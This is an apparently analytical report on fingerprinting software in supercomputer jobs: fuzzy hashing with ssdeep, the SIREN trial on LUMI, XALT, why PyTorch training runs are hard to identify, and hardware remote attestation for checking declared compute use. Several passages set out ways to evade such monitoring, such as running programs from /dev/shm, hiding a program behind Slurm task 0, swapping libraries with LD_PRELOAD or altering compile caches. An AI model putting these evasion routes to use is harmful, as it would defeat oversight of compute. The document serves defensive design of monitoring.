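Custom code makes up a good part of the unknown class. Of the 1,683,850 Stampede jobs from 2014 that Gallo and colleagues examined, 238,929, or 14 per cent, had executables whose names and paths matched none of 121 widely used applications. Users had compiled many of these programs themselves, with names such as `a.out`, `main` and `data`. For another 475,280 jobs, the centre had no application information. The team tried sorting the unfamiliar jobs into 12 broad types, such as molecular dynamics or fluid dynamics, but the share it could classify hardly rose, which suggests that custom programs are not simply standard ones under other names.

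Jakobsche and Ciorba also suggest comparing an unfamiliar program with the same user's earlier programs. A similar search for the closest match helped Jakobsche and colleagues identify an unnamed program on LUMI. A user's history should help most with code under steady development. A researcher who edits a fluid simulation every day leaves most function names unchanged, so each build should score high for similarity to the previous day's, even if no other user has similar code.

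The history is no help with a new user or a new project. Even with a history, a new program may match an old one but do something different, because programs from one research group often contain the same in-house library. A cheat could also change a program in small steps, each close enough to the last to pass. Comparing each build with the first one the user ran in the allocation, as well as with the last, would make this harder, but it could flag honest users, whose code also changes over time.

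Much custom code runs through an interpreter and never becomes an executable. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) covered 868 researchers who program, mostly at American universities. Their most common languages were Python, R and MATLAB. Only 9.5 per cent said that people outside their group reused their code most of the time or always, so another centre's list of known programs would seldom include that code.

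### Code written by AI

AI systems make it much easier to write a program for a single job. If researchers run many such programs on clusters, the unknown class should grow, and a user's past jobs should become less useful for predicting their next ones. No published study seems to have measured this.

Plenty of evidence shows that AI is producing more code, but the figures below count changes to code rather than new programs, and most of that code will never run on a research cluster. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), a report from the largest code-sharing site, describes record numbers of commits as developers work with AI agents. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports that commits rose sixfold in a year to 7.4 billion a month. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that the share of pull requests, or proposed changes,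 that began with an agent's draft rose from 17 per cent in March to above 40 per cent in September.

The evidence from scientists is older and suggests that they use AI mainly to write scripts. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 researchers' accounts of using AI for a programming task. Data handling, plotting, debugging, mathematical computing and statistics made up 76 per cent of the tasks they could classify. Researchers often do such work in Python or R scripts rather than in compiled programs. The accounts date from the summer of 2025, when most of the scientists surveyed used ChatGPT and very few used coding agents.

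ARCHER2's records show no obvious surge in unrecognised software so far. According to Turner, it took 23.2 per cent of the computing time in December 2021 and 16.3 per cent in January 2022. The shares in the two months of 2026 were similar, at 21.0 and 16.2 per cent. This is weak evidence, because the centre can add patterns for programs that use a lot of time, and it counts Python jobs separately.

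It is also unclear whether AI-written programs would be easy or hard to match. *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* (2025) cites an analysis of almost 200 million lines of code in which copying and pasting increased as AI use grew. Programs built from the same copied functions might resemble one another, so a classifier could mistake one user's program for another's. But an agent can also rename every function in a program within minutes, and the Basel classifier relied most on function names.

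## Fuzzy hashing of jobs on the LUMI supercomputer

Jakobsche and colleagues built SIREN (Software Identification and Recognition) for LUMI to collect executables when people run them, a part of the method that Jakobsche and Ciorba had not built. SIREN collected data from volunteers' jobs between 11 December 2024 and 7 March 2025, in the method's first trial on real users' work.

LUMI has about 260,000 processor cores and 12,000 graphics processors, and about 200 people use it in a typical month. LUMI's terms of use (2026) limit each user to the purposes for which it granted access, as set out in a research plan, a proposal or a contract. LUMI can suspend an account without notice if it has good reason to suspect a breach. LUMI's call for volunteers, *Application Fingerprinting* (2025), presents SIREN as having a milder aim than enforcing these terms, which is to help support staff spot misconfigured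 and inefficient jobs.

### Loading a library into every process

When a dynamically linked program starts, the dynamic linker loads the shared libraries the program needs. `LD_PRELOAD` is an environment variable, a named setting that each process passes to the processes it starts. It tells the linker to load a particular library before all the others. That library can contain one function that runs before the program's own code and another that runs when the program ends.

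The documentation for XALT, an older monitoring tool that uses the same technique, illustrates it with a program that prints only `Hello World!`. When a small library is preloaded, the unchanged executable also prints a line before the greeting and another after it.

The volunteers on LUMI loaded a module called `siren`, which set `LD_PRELOAD` to SIREN's own library, `siren.so`. From then on, collection worked as follows:

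1. The library loads into each new process and looks up the path of the running executable through `/proc/self/exe`, a link that Linux itself maintains. A process that calls itself `kswapd0` would still reveal which file it came from.
2. It sorts the process by the location of that file. If the file is in one of eleven system directories, such as `/usr/` or `/bin/`, SIREN records only the file's details (size, owner, dates and so on) and the shared libraries it has loaded. There is little point in hashing `bash` a hundred thousand times.
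3. For any other program, it also records the loaded modules, the compilers named in the file and the files mapped into memory. It computes the same three ssdeep hashes as in Basel (raw bytes, printable strings and symbol names).
4. It sends all this to a central server, which stores it in a database.

The messages travel by UDP, a network protocol in which the sender doesn't wait for confirmation, so the user's program keeps running even if the server is down or the network is busy. Some messages get lost, but in the trial this left gaps in only about 0.02 per cent of jobs, or roughly three. SIREN also hashes the lists of modules, compilers and libraries with ssdeep, so the analyst can still compare lists when part of one is missing.

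Sorting by directory leaves a loophole. SIREN's system directories include everything under `/dev/` and `/var/`, but on most Linux machines any user can write to `/dev/shm` and `/var/tmp`. Unless the site forbids running programs from those two directories, a user could copy a program into one, and SIREN would treat it as system software and take no fuzzy hash. A narrower list of system directories would fix this.

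SIREN also collects data from only one process of a parallel program, the one Slurm numbers 0, to avoid storing the same information thousands of times. But Slurm can start different programs under different numbers in a single launch, so somebody could give number 0 to an innocent program and the other numbers to the program they want to hide.

The hash of an executable doesn't establish what a process will do, because a library preloaded with `LD_PRELOAD` can replace functions the program calls, such as the one that opens files, without changing the executable or its hash. SIREN's list of the libraries each process loaded offers some protection. On LUMI, 160,904 of the 161,418 recorded runs of `bash` loaded the usual libraries, and the rest loaded one of two other sets. Those differences were probably harmless, but an operator could look for harmful ones by comparing these lists. SIREN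 doesn't record the libraries' contents, so it would miss a library that somebody had altered but left under the same name and path.

### XALT and exact hashes

XALT also records the modules, libraries and file details of the programs people run, but it identifies each executable by a SHA-1 hash, an older cryptographic hash. It collects more information when programs are built. According to XALT, a site installs a wrapper around the linker that adds a watermark to each executable and logs the libraries that went into it.

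A centre can use these records to list its most-used programs by computing time or number of users. Recording a run takes less than a hundredth of a second. To keep the database manageable, a site can have XALT record only a sample of short runs, and a small job that crashes usually leaves no record. These gaps matter less for usage statistics than for checking declared purposes. XALT records large parallel jobs when they start, which is more helpful for finding big training runs.

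After someone rebuilds a program, XALT can link the new file to the old one only by the file name or the build log, whereas SIREN can compare their fuzzy hashes. But the version of SIREN described computes no exact hash of a file's contents, so it can't confirm that two files are identical. It does hash the file's path, but only to tell apart programs that run one after another under the same process number. Storing both exact and fuzzy hashes of the contents would add little overhead.

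### Twelve volunteers

Jakobsche and colleagues report a total of 2,317,859 processes, but their breakdown by user shows that this counts only programs in system directories. Adding the 9,042 processes that ran programs from elsewhere and the 23,316 that ran a centrally installed Python interpreter gives 2,350,217, which is 1.4 per cent more.

One of the twelve volunteers accounts for 11,782 of the 13,448 jobs, or 88 per cent. These jobs started 1.7 million processes, all from system directories. This person may have needed only standard utilities, but SIREN could not collect data from inside containers or from statically linked programs, and a job that did its main work in one of those would leave the same kind of record.

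Jakobsche and colleagues labelled the 9,042 other processes by searching their file names and paths for the names of known software, much as ARCHER2 does. More than half came from Miniconda, a Python distribution, so their label reveals little about what they did. The table shows some of the rest.

| Label | Users | Jobs | Processes | Distinct files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GROMACS | 2 | 215 | 2,104 | 1 |
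| LAMMPS | 2 | 226 | 226 | 5 |
| Amber | 1 | 27 | 889 | 2 |
| ICON | 1 | 64 | 625 | 175 |
| Unknown | 1 | 3 | 17 | 7 |

GROMACS, LAMMPS and Amber simulate molecules, and ICON is a climate model. Only the programs in the last row had names and paths that matched nothing.

### Identifying the unnamed program

To identify the unnamed program, the team compared its six ssdeep hashes with those of every labelled program and ranked the results by average score. All ten of the closest matches were ICON files. Some had the same scores as each other, so the ten fit into seven rows:

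| ICON files | Modules | Compilers | Libraries | Raw bytes | Strings | Symbol names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 83 | 90 | 100 |
| 1 | 94 | 100 | 57 | 68 | 83 | 100 |
| 1 | 82 | 100 | 57 | 69 | 80 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 85 | 82 |
| 2 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 71 | 82 |
| 2 | 94 | 100 | 57 | 0 | 69 | 82 |

The identification is convincing, but XALT's exact hash would have found the match too. The best match scored 100 on every comparison, including the raw bytes, so it was very probably the same file under a different name.

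The last six files are better evidence for the method. They scored 0 on raw bytes, so an operator who hashed only those would have seen no connection with the unnamed program. But their symbol names scored 82 and their printable strings between 69 and 85. This pattern is expected from the tests on recompiled programs.

In the table, ssdeep matched the raw bytes only when the symbol names scored 100, and found no similarity in the bytes when the list of names had changed even moderately. A different compiler probably didn't cause the differences, because the compiler lists scored 100 in every row. Jakobsche and colleagues suggest different build settings, a different version or changes to the code as possible causes. They add that a large package can contain several programs, so some of the six may be other programs from the same package as the unnamed one, rather than rebuilds of it.

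Ranking by average score may be misleading. Three of the six hashes describe the modules, compilers and libraries, which depend as much on the user's working habits as on the program. If one person built two unrelated programs with the same setup, those three hashes could all score 100 and the other three 0, for an average of 50, compared with 67 for the lowest of the ten ICON files. An operator would do better to require a good score on symbol names or strings before considering the other hashes.

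The unnamed program and the ICON files almost certainly came from the same volunteer. ICON's 625 processes and the unnamed program's 17 add up to 642, the number of processes that one of the twelve volunteers ran from outside the system directories. The trial therefore supports comparing a user's new program with that user's earlier ones. It doesn't show that the method can match one person's build of a program to another person's, which is harder because the two may use different compilers and settings.

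### Libraries as a second source of evidence

The search showed only that the unnamed program resembled files whose names contained `icon`. To check whether those files were related to climate, Jakobsche and colleagues looked at the shared libraries the files loaded. These included HDF5 and NetCDF, which store large scientific datasets, and the Fortran libraries common in older simulation codes. The most specific clue was `climatedt`, which refers to the Climate Digital Twin, a European project that simulates the changing climate.

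Together these clues make a climate model very likely, but some are weaker than others. Many other fields use HDF5 and Fortran. The team found the libraries by searching for substrings, and one result, `climatedt-yaml`, was apparently a general-purpose library for reading settings files, included in the climate project's software. If so, `climatedt` may be part of a directory name, which users can choose as freely as a file name. A program can also load a library without using it. None of this is a problem if the user is honest, but someone who wanted a job to look like climate research could easily add such libraries.

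### One user, 175 versions of ICON

The volunteer who ran ICON used at least 175 different executables in 64 jobs, or about two new files a day over the 87-day trial. Some may be different programs from the ICON package, and others are probably successive builds by somebody changing the model or its settings.

A list of approved exact hashes would be impractical for this person, because staff would have to approve two new files a day or the system would flag honest work just as often. For GROMACS, a single hash would have covered all 2,104 processes from both users. Exact lists therefore suit finished software that many people share, but not software under development. Large AI developers change their training code constantly, so they may resemble the ICON user more than the GROMACS users.

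An operator could instead approve any file whose symbol names score at least 80 against an approved build of ICON. All ten files in the table would pass, but Jakobsche and colleagues don't publish scores for the other ICON files, so it isn't clear how many of the 175 would. A user could also easily abuse the rule by putting a mining routine inside an existing function, which would leave the list of names unchanged. The raw-byte score might fall to 0, but that also happens after honest rebuilds.

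### What the trial did not test

Jakobsche and colleagues report no accuracy rate, and the trial could not have produced a meaningful one. It consisted of one search for an unnamed program, with scores for only one of the seven files labeled "unknown". The published results also list only the ten best matches, so they don't show how closely any unrelated program matched.

The known labels came from file and path names, the evidence that fuzzy hashes are supposed to improve on. If a volunteer had named a mining program `icon`, the team would have labeled it ICON, and later copies of the miner would have matched it. For a reliable collection, an operator would need to start from executables that its own staff had built or checked.

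The volunteers in the trial had no reason to hide anything. They knew about the monitoring, chose which jobs to include and could unload the module whenever they liked. Jakobsche and colleagues say the data do not represent how people use LUMI in general. Loading such a tool by default would bring in more users, but an unwilling one could still unload it. According to ALCF's help page *XALT*, users of the Polaris supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory can turn the monitoring off with `module unload xalt`, and ALCF asks those who do to email the reason.

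### Static programs and containers

A statically linked program never calls the dynamic linker, so `LD_PRELOAD` has no effect on it and SIREN records nothing. XALT can track such a program only if somebody built it with XALT's linker wrapper.

The file is still on disk, however, and an operator who finds it by other means can examine it. Lu, Jones and Furlani (2011), in *Automatically Mining Program Build Information via Signature Matching*, used an antivirus scanner to search executables for known library code, with one signature for each of about 100,000 library routines. In tests on eight scientific applications, the scanner correctly identified all the libraries they knew were in the files. The method doesn't need a symbol table, so it also works on stripped programs. By their formula, scanning a 10 MB executable took a little over a minute on one of their machines. The scan lists the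 libraries but doesn't name the program, though the list is a useful start when examining an unfamiliar file.

Containers are probably the bigger gap. A container packages a program with its own copies of the system files it needs, and the program uses those instead of the cluster's. On LUMI, the `LD_PRELOAD` setting carries over into a container but the directory that holds `siren.so` does not, so the linker finds nothing to load. For this reason, LUMI turned away volunteers who mainly ran containers. That may well have excluded many AI users, since AI software often comes in containers. LUMI's *Containers* (2026), a page from its training course, refers AI users to a separate guide.

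Making the directory visible inside the container should be simple, but `siren.so` would also have to work with whatever versions of the system libraries the container has. XALT's developers ran into this kind of problem and, according to its release notes, removed its dependence on a compression library to support containers better. XALT's database now also records whether a program ran in a container.

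Jakobsche and colleagues planned to extend SIREN to more users and to processes inside containers. No account of either extension seems to have appeared by December 2026. In *About Me and HPC*, Jakobsche describes working mostly on monitoring with eBPF, a Linux feature that lets administrators run small tracing programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system.

That could close both gaps, because the kernel has to start every process, including those that are statically linked or in a container. *denet, A lightweight command-line tool for process monitoring in benchmarking and beyond* (2025) describes experimental support for observing processes this way, including those inside containers, without changing the program. denet measures performance and doesn't identify software, so an operator would have to add the hashing. The volunteers could switch off SIREN, but an ordinary user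 couldn't switch off a tracing program in the kernel. An outside inspector would still have to trust whoever controls the kernel.

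## What a PyTorch training job looks like to a fuzzy hash

Most AI training jobs are Python programs that use PyTorch, an open-source library for building and training neural networks. Nobody appears to have published a test of fuzzy hashing on such jobs. The Basel data contained no deep-learning framework, and LUMI turned away volunteers who mainly ran containers. But PyTorch's documentation describes which programs a job starts and which files it writes, so one can infer what the hashes would show.

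On LUMI, a training job on four nodes might start like this, leaving out the options that help the nodes find one another:

```
srun --nodes=4 --ntasks-per-node=1 \
  singularity exec pytorch.sif \
  torchrun --nnodes=4 --nproc-per-node=8 \
  train.py config/train_gpt2.py
```

Singularity opens the container image `pytorch.sif` and runs `torchrun` inside it. `torchrun` starts eight copies of `train.py` on each node, one per GPU. The script comes from nanoGPT, a small public program for training language models like OpenAI's GPT-2.

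### The layers of the job

The SIREN column below shows what SIREN would collect if the same job ran outside a container, since it recorded nothing inside one.

| Layer | Is it a file? | Basel method | SIREN | What a match would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container image | Yes, one large file | Not hashed | Not hashed | Which software was available |
| Launcher, `torchrun` | Yes, a short script | Not hashed | Probably hashed as a script | The job started through PyTorch's launcher |
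| Python interpreter | Yes, an executable | Hashed | Hashed only if the user installed it | The job runs Python |
| PyTorch and GPU libraries | Yes, shared libraries | Not hashed | Names listed, contents not hashed | The job loaded PyTorch |
| Training script | Yes, text | Not hashed | Hashed if the interpreter is the system's | The main script is a known one |
| Configuration | A file or command-line options | Not hashed | Not hashed | The model's size and training settings |
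| Model and data | Yes, often many files | Not hashed | Not hashed | Which model and which data |
| GPU code compiled during the job | Usually, in a cache | Not hashed | Not hashed | Some of the calculations |

One image can serve many purposes. LUMI's *PyTorch/2.7.1-rocm-6.2.4-python-3.12-singularity-20250827* describes an image that contains PyTorch, DeepSpeed (which spreads large training runs over many GPUs) and vLLM (which serves finished models to users). An exact hash would identify a centre's standard image well, because users share the same file. A fuzzy hash would be very coarse, with each character of the ssdeep signature representing about 200 MB of a 10 GB image.

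Neither hash covers code outside the image. PDC, a Swedish computing centre, suggests that users install extra Python packages in their home or project directories and point the container to them. Two jobs can therefore use the same image but run different code.

The launcher is itself a Python script. According to PyTorch's *torchrun (Elastic Launch)*, the launcher normally starts each worker with its own interpreter, though the user can specify another through the variable `PYTHON_EXEC`. In this example Slurm starts one `torchrun` per node, and the workers inherit its process number. SIREN records only processes numbered 0, so it would record the launcher and eight workers on the first node and nothing on the other nodes. A job on 400 nodes would produce the same set of records. `torchrun` also gives each worker the total number of workers in the variable `WORLD_SIZE`, which SIREN could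 easily collect but doesn't.

The interpreter is the only layer that the Basel method would hash. In the LUMI trial, Jakobsche and colleagues found that one volunteer's 673 Miniconda jobs used only five distinct files, whatever the jobs were computing. A fuzzy hash should still be better than an exact hash at matching two users' copies of the same interpreter build. Conda, the package manager that Miniconda installs, usually writes the installation path into the interpreter's file, which gives each copy a different exact hash, but ssdeep should score the copies as very similar.

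The libraries are more informative. Papka, Vishwanath and Simini (2025), in *Evaluating the Usage of Python Libraries on a Production Supercomputer*, used XALT to record what Python jobs loaded on Argonne's Polaris supercomputer. Papka's poster for the study lists files such as `libtorch_cpu.so` and `libtorch_cuda.so`. These names are good evidence that a job loaded PyTorch, and the second also suggests a build for NVIDIA GPUs.

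### Four jobs from one container

Suppose a user runs four jobs from the same image:

```
torchrun --nproc-per-node=8 train.py config/train_gpt2.py
python train.py config/finetune_shakespeare.py
python train.py config/eval_gpt2.py
vllm serve gpt2
```

The first command pretrains a model, which means training it from random parameters on a large body of text. The second fine-tunes an existing model on Shakespeare, the third measures how well a finished model predicts text, and the fourth makes a model available to answer requests. Within each row of the table, entries with the same letter have the same fingerprint. The entries follow from the commands and are not measurements.

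| Fingerprint | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Evaluation | Serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container image | A | A | A | A |
| Interpreter (raw bytes, strings, symbols) | B | B | B | B |
| PyTorch library files | C | C | C | C |
| Main script | D | D | D | E |
| Main AI packages loaded | PyTorch | PyTorch, Transformers | PyTorch, Transformers | PyTorch, Transformers, vLLM |
| Configuration | F | G | H | I |
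| Starting parameters | Random | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | GPT-2 |

The Basel method would hash only the interpreter, so it would give all four jobs the same label. A hash of the main script would distinguish serving from the other jobs, but only because the user chose a different program for it. Evaluation is also inference, since it leaves the parameters unchanged, yet it has the same script hash as pretraining. AI code commonly combines training and inference in one script. For example, *train_gpt2.py* in another GPT-2 project is headed "Reference code for GPT-2 training and inference".

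A full list of packages would separate pretraining from fine-tuning and evaluation, because nanoGPT imports Transformers, a library of ready-made models, only when it loads GPT-2's parameters. It would not separate fine-tuning from evaluation. Finding vLLM in memory would suggest serving but would not rule out training, because reinforcement learning jobs often use vLLM to generate answers and then train the model on them. CSC, the Finnish centre that hosts LUMI, has moved vLLM into a separate module on its Roihu system, so the list of loaded modules there may also show who is using it.

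### A model a hundred times larger

nanoGPT reads the size of the model from its settings. Suppose the user changes only three of them:

| Setting | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Layers, L | 12 | 40 |
| Attention heads | 12 | 40 |
| Width, d | 768 | 5,120 |

Each layer of such a model has about 12d² parameters, and the table that turns words into numbers has V × d, where V is the vocabulary of 50,257 word pieces. The total is roughly

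N = 12Ld² + Vd.

Small: 84.9 million + 38.6 million = 123.5 million

Large: 12,583 million + 257 million = 12,840 million

The large model has 104 times as many parameters. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each word piece of training data. If the user also increases the data in proportion, the total computation grows by a factor of 104², or nearly 11,000.

None of the executable hashes changes. The image, the interpreter, the libraries and `train.py` are the same files as before, because the new numbers are in the configuration file. SIREN does not hash that file or record the command line that names it. In a milder example from nanoGPT's documentation on Mintlify, the same script evaluates models from 124 million to 1,558 million parameters, and only the configuration file changes.

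In practice, the user would probably need a different trainer for the large model. nanoGPT keeps a full copy of the model on every GPU, which would take about 205 GB at the usual 16 bytes per parameter during training, more than most GPUs can hold. DeepSpeed, which is in the same image, can divide the model among GPUs. A DeepSpeed script would have a different hash from nanoGPT's, but the same script could also train models of many sizes.

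If the user edits the numbers in `train.py` itself, the script's hash will probably change, but only slightly. For a script of 15,000 bytes, ssdeep uses a block size of 384 and produces about 39 characters, one for each piece of the file. Editing three neighbouring lines would change one or two of those characters, giving a score of 99 or 96. Running an automatic formatter over the script could alter every piece and lower the score to 0 without changing the computation. The score measures how much of the text changed, which has little to do with the size of the training run.

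Slurm's records of nodes and running time are better evidence of scale, and nobody needs a hash to read them.

### What SIREN recovers from Python jobs

SIREN collects two things that the Basel method does not, a fuzzy hash of the main Python script and the names of imported packages. The LUMI trial produced these counts for interpreters in system directories:

| Interpreter | Users | Jobs | Processes | Distinct scripts |
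|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python 3.6 | 1 | 28 | 14,884 | 6 |
| Python 3.11 | 1 | 8 | 8,402 | 5 |
| Python 3.10 | 2 | 30 | 30 | 27 |

One volunteer, almost certainly the one who ran the ICON climate model, started 23,286 of these 23,316 processes with at most eleven scripts. Two others ran Python 30 times between them, using 27 different scripts. A list of approved script hashes would have worked well for the first volunteer and badly for the other two. Jakobsche and colleagues do not publish similarity scores for the scripts, so it isn't clear whether the 27 were small variations on a few originals.

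These counts leave out the Miniconda jobs. SIREN treats an interpreter in a user's own directory as an ordinary program and hashes its machine code. According to the published description, it doesn't hash the script. It would work better if it recognised Python wherever it is installed and always hashed the script.

SIREN finds imported packages by reading the process's memory map, which is Linux's list of the files mapped into that process's memory. When Python imports a package with compiled parts, those parts appear in the list. Modules written purely in Python don't appear, because the interpreter reads and closes their files without mapping them. All three users' jobs showed `heapq` and `struct`, two small standard modules with compiled parts. Some also showed `numpy`, `pandas`, `scipy` or `mpi4py`.

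PyTorch has large compiled parts, so it would show up in the memory map. But `train.py` imports nanoGPT's neural network from a second file, `model.py`, which is pure Python. The memory map would not list that file, and SIREN hashes only the main script. A user could replace the whole network without changing anything that SIREN records.

SIREN can also miss a job's Python packages because of when it collects data. Its library runs when a process starts, before Python has imported anything, and again just before the process ends. Only the second run can detect the packages, and it probably never happens if Slurm kills the job at its time limit.

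*Monitoring Scientific Python Usage on a Supercomputer* (Thomas, Stephey and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem at NERSC, the main research computing centre of the US Department of Energy. The monitor there also reported imports only when Python exited normally. Some users trained models in chains of dozens of jobs, each resuming where the last had hit its time limit, and the monitor could miss the entire chain. A check on training runs should catch this kind of job. Sending the list of packages every few minutes would fix the problem.

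Even a complete list shows only what a job loaded, not what it used. When Thomas and colleagues contacted people whose large jobs had imported Dask, a package for parallel computing, several didn't know they were using it, because another package had imported it.

### How other centres see Python

AI software on LUMI usually runs in containers. CSC no longer provides its own PyTorch module for LUMI and recommends ready-made containers instead. LUMI's *Installing Python packages* suggests the preinstalled Python mainly for people who need fewer than five extra packages.

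Users can also start Python directly from these container files. Training notes from LUMI (2026) show how to check an image's Python version and packages without loading any module. If SIREN worked inside containers, its rule about system directories would also need to change, because anyone who builds a container decides what goes into its `/usr/bin`, and a program there may be the user's own.

At NERSC, 63 per cent of Python users loaded the centre's own Python module in early 2021, but only 5 per cent of Python jobs ran with it. Most jobs used environments that users had built themselves. NERSC now says that about 80 per cent of its Python users have custom conda environments, and it strongly recommends containers for large jobs. On Polaris, 160 PyTorch users worked only in custom environments, while 110 used the standard one at least some of the time. An operator who fingerprinted only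 centrally installed software would miss most of this use.

The NERSC monitor avoids some of SIREN's gaps. It reads Python's list of imported modules, which includes those without compiled parts, and it works inside the centre's containers. It also records the number of nodes and the path of the main script. In 2021 it tracked only about 50 packages, to limit network traffic. Users could opt out by changing one variable, and whole collaborations opted out this way, sometimes unintentionally because their set-up scripts overwrote the variable.

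This works at scale for counting PyTorch users. Between May and November 2024, NERSC recorded more than 1,000 of them, about twice as many as for TensorFlow. On Polaris, XALT lengthened a single import from 1.50 to 1.74 seconds, and 95 imports from about 13 to 19 seconds, although the 95-import figure varied a lot. These delays would hardly affect a training run that lasts days.

### GPU code compiled during the job

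PyTorch can also produce new machine code while a job is running. The function `torch.compile` records the model's operations as a graph. PyTorch then writes GPU routines, known as kernels, for these operations in a language called Triton, and Triton compiles them for the GPU in use. nanoGPT does this by default. Ulgen explains in *Compile Time Caching in torch.compile* that the results normally go into a directory such as `/tmp/torchinductor_myusername` so later runs can reuse them.

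ssdeep could hash these files, but neither the Basel method nor SIREN looks for them. Both examine the file from which a process starts, and GPU kernels never run as processes of their own.

The compiled code depends on the model. Ulgen and Larsen write in *Compile Time Caching Configuration* that PyTorch reuses a compiled graph only when the operations, input array sizes and settings are the same. The model with 104 times the parameters should therefore leave new files in the cache, even though no executable has changed.

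The cache might also help tell training from evaluation. Training includes a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter, and PyTorch has to compile code for it. An evaluation job doesn't need that code. No published study seems to have tested this on a cluster, but it looks more promising than hashing the interpreter again.

Several features of PyTorch training jobs make them difficult to check with fuzzy hashes. Red Hat's *Understanding Triton Cache* (2025) explains that Triton names each kernel's directory after a SHA-256 hash of the kernel's source, the Triton version, the type of GPU and the compilation options. Upgrading Triton or moving to a different type of GPU therefore changes the names even if the training script stays the same. PyTorch also times several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest, so two runs of the same job may leave different code. By default,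 it passes large matrix multiplications to prebuilt libraries, which don't change with the model.

The amount of data can also be a problem. In a forum post, *What is accumulating in /tmp/torchinductor_{USER}/triton?*, a user reports a training run that crashed after hundreds of gigabytes had built up in that directory. Serving a model also leaves compiled code, and vLLM keeps its own cache in a directory whose name depends on the settings and the model's code.

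The user controls the cache. One variable moves it and another switches it off. A user can also copy a cache from another machine, or have Triton substitute a different kernel for the one it would have compiled. The cache is useful evidence about an honest job, but a dishonest user could easily alter it.

### Trainers written in C and CUDA

Some training programs don't use Python at all. Andrej Karpathy's *llm.c* (2024) trains GPT-2 models in C and CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming GPUs. At the time it was about 7 per cent faster than the development version of PyTorch, so avoiding Python need not slow a training run down. A user builds and starts it with two commands:

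```
make train_gpt2cu
mpirun -np 8 ./train_gpt2cu
```

Here the executable contains the training program itself. Its symbol table has names containing `gpt2_forward`, `gpt2_backward` and `gpt2_update`, which refer to the main steps of training. The Basel method could recognise this program much as it recognised Velvet, even if the user had renamed the file `a.out`.

Symbol hashes should also remain similar across different builds. One build option changes the precision of the arithmetic, and another adds a faster routine from NVIDIA's cuDNN library. Both change the machine code but leave most function names alone. Nobody seems to have published similarity scores for these builds, which would take an afternoon to produce.

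A match would still not identify the training run. The project's instructions include a script that starts four copies of `train_gpt2cu`, each with a different learning rate. The learning rate and the dataset are command-line options, so changing either one does not change the executable's hash. The same program can train several sizes of GPT-2, and it also runs inference to generate sample text.

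Recognition also depends on having a copy of the program to compare. Volunteers have rewritten *llm.c* in Go, Java, Rust, Swift and other languages, and the function names and machine code of these versions are unlikely to match the original's. For a company's private trainer, there would be no copy to compare. At best, an operator would see it labelled "unknown", and the Basel classifier gave that label to only three quarters of unfamiliar programs. Stripping the symbol table would remove most of the remaining evidence.

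### Which declarations the evidence can support

An operator could support the declaration "this job uses PyTorch" with a monitor that works inside containers and reports before the job ends. The evidence would be the loaded libraries, since a hash of the interpreter shows only that the job runs Python. But the declaration is easy to fake, because adding `import torch` to a cryptocurrency miner would load the expected libraries.

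It is harder to show that a job does not use PyTorch. PyTorch might be missing from the records because the job ran in a container, reached its time limit or ran in an environment without the monitor. Even a job that doesn't use PyTorch could be training AI, since *llm.c* trains language models without it.

An operator could check some narrower declarations with exact hashes. If a user declares the centre's standard image and an approved version of `train.py`, two exact hashes can confirm that those files are unchanged. For a compiled trainer such as *llm.c*, a fuzzy hash could support a claim that a job runs some version of it, provided the executable's symbol table is intact.

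None of this supports the claim that the job is the declared training run. For that, the operator would also need to identify the imported modules, the configuration, the starting parameters and the training data, and to know that the job used them. Fuzzy hashes are poorly suited to identifying most of these. Two configuration files that differ only in the three settings above might score around 90, although the training runs they describe differ enormously in size. A complete list of exact hashes would be much stronger evidence, but only if the operator could trust the machine that produced it.

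## Exact hashes attested by hardware

A hash can be trusted only if whoever computed it can be trusted. On LUMI, SIREN ran inside the volunteers' own processes, and they could switch it off. A research centre controls its machines and can hash its users' files itself, but an outside inspector has to rely on the company or government that runs the machines. That operator could submit the hash of a harmless file while running a different one. Even an honestly computed fuzzy hash can mislead if somebody has altered the file for that purpose.

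### Fuzzy hashes and deliberate manipulation

Kornblum designed ssdeep to help investigators find related files, not to resist people who know how it works. Baier and Breitinger pointed out in 2011 that his proposal lacked a thorough security analysis, and they presented several ways an adversary might evade it. *Essential Characteristics of Approximate Matching Algorithms* (Singh, 2021) summarizes the published analyses as showing that ssdeep does not withstand an active adversary, whether files are checked against a list of forbidden files or approved ones. Researchers have also found security weaknesses in sdhash.

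Checking software against an approved list by fuzzy hash can fail even when nobody attacks the hash. *Approximate Matching* (Breitinger, Guttman and colleagues, 2014), a publication of the American standards agency NIST, gives the example of an `ssh` server with a backdoor, which would approximately match the ordinary one. The high score is correct, since the files are similar, but it is no reason to approve the server with the backdoor. Breitinger and colleagues also want the designers of such algorithms to state whether they included any protection against manipulation.

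A cryptographic hash reveals whether a file has been altered, because any change to the file gives a different hash. But it doesn't prevent false reports, since anyone can copy a hash's 64 hexadecimal digits from an old message.

### Remote attestation step by step

In remote attestation, trusted hardware signs a statement about exactly which software a computer has loaded. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an informational document from the internet standards body IETF, an attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the attester. In a check on a training run, the attester is the server that runs the job and the relying party is the inspector.

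The evidence comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the computer, including its operating system and administrators. Recent AMD and Intel server processors can isolate a whole virtual machine (VM), which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Running work this way is known as confidential computing. On an AMD processor, attestation works roughly as follows:

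1. As the VM loads, a security processor on the chip hashes its memory one page at a time. According to Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*, it updates the running value LD with each page: LD := Hash(LD || page || page metadata), where || means joining the data end to end. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so changing or reordering any page changes the final result.
2. The host computer supplies a hash of the VM's settings, which the processor copies into its report. Software inside the VM checks that the settings it received have this hash.
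3. The processor signs the report with a key that the VM and the host cannot read. The report also includes a fresh random number from the verifier, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.
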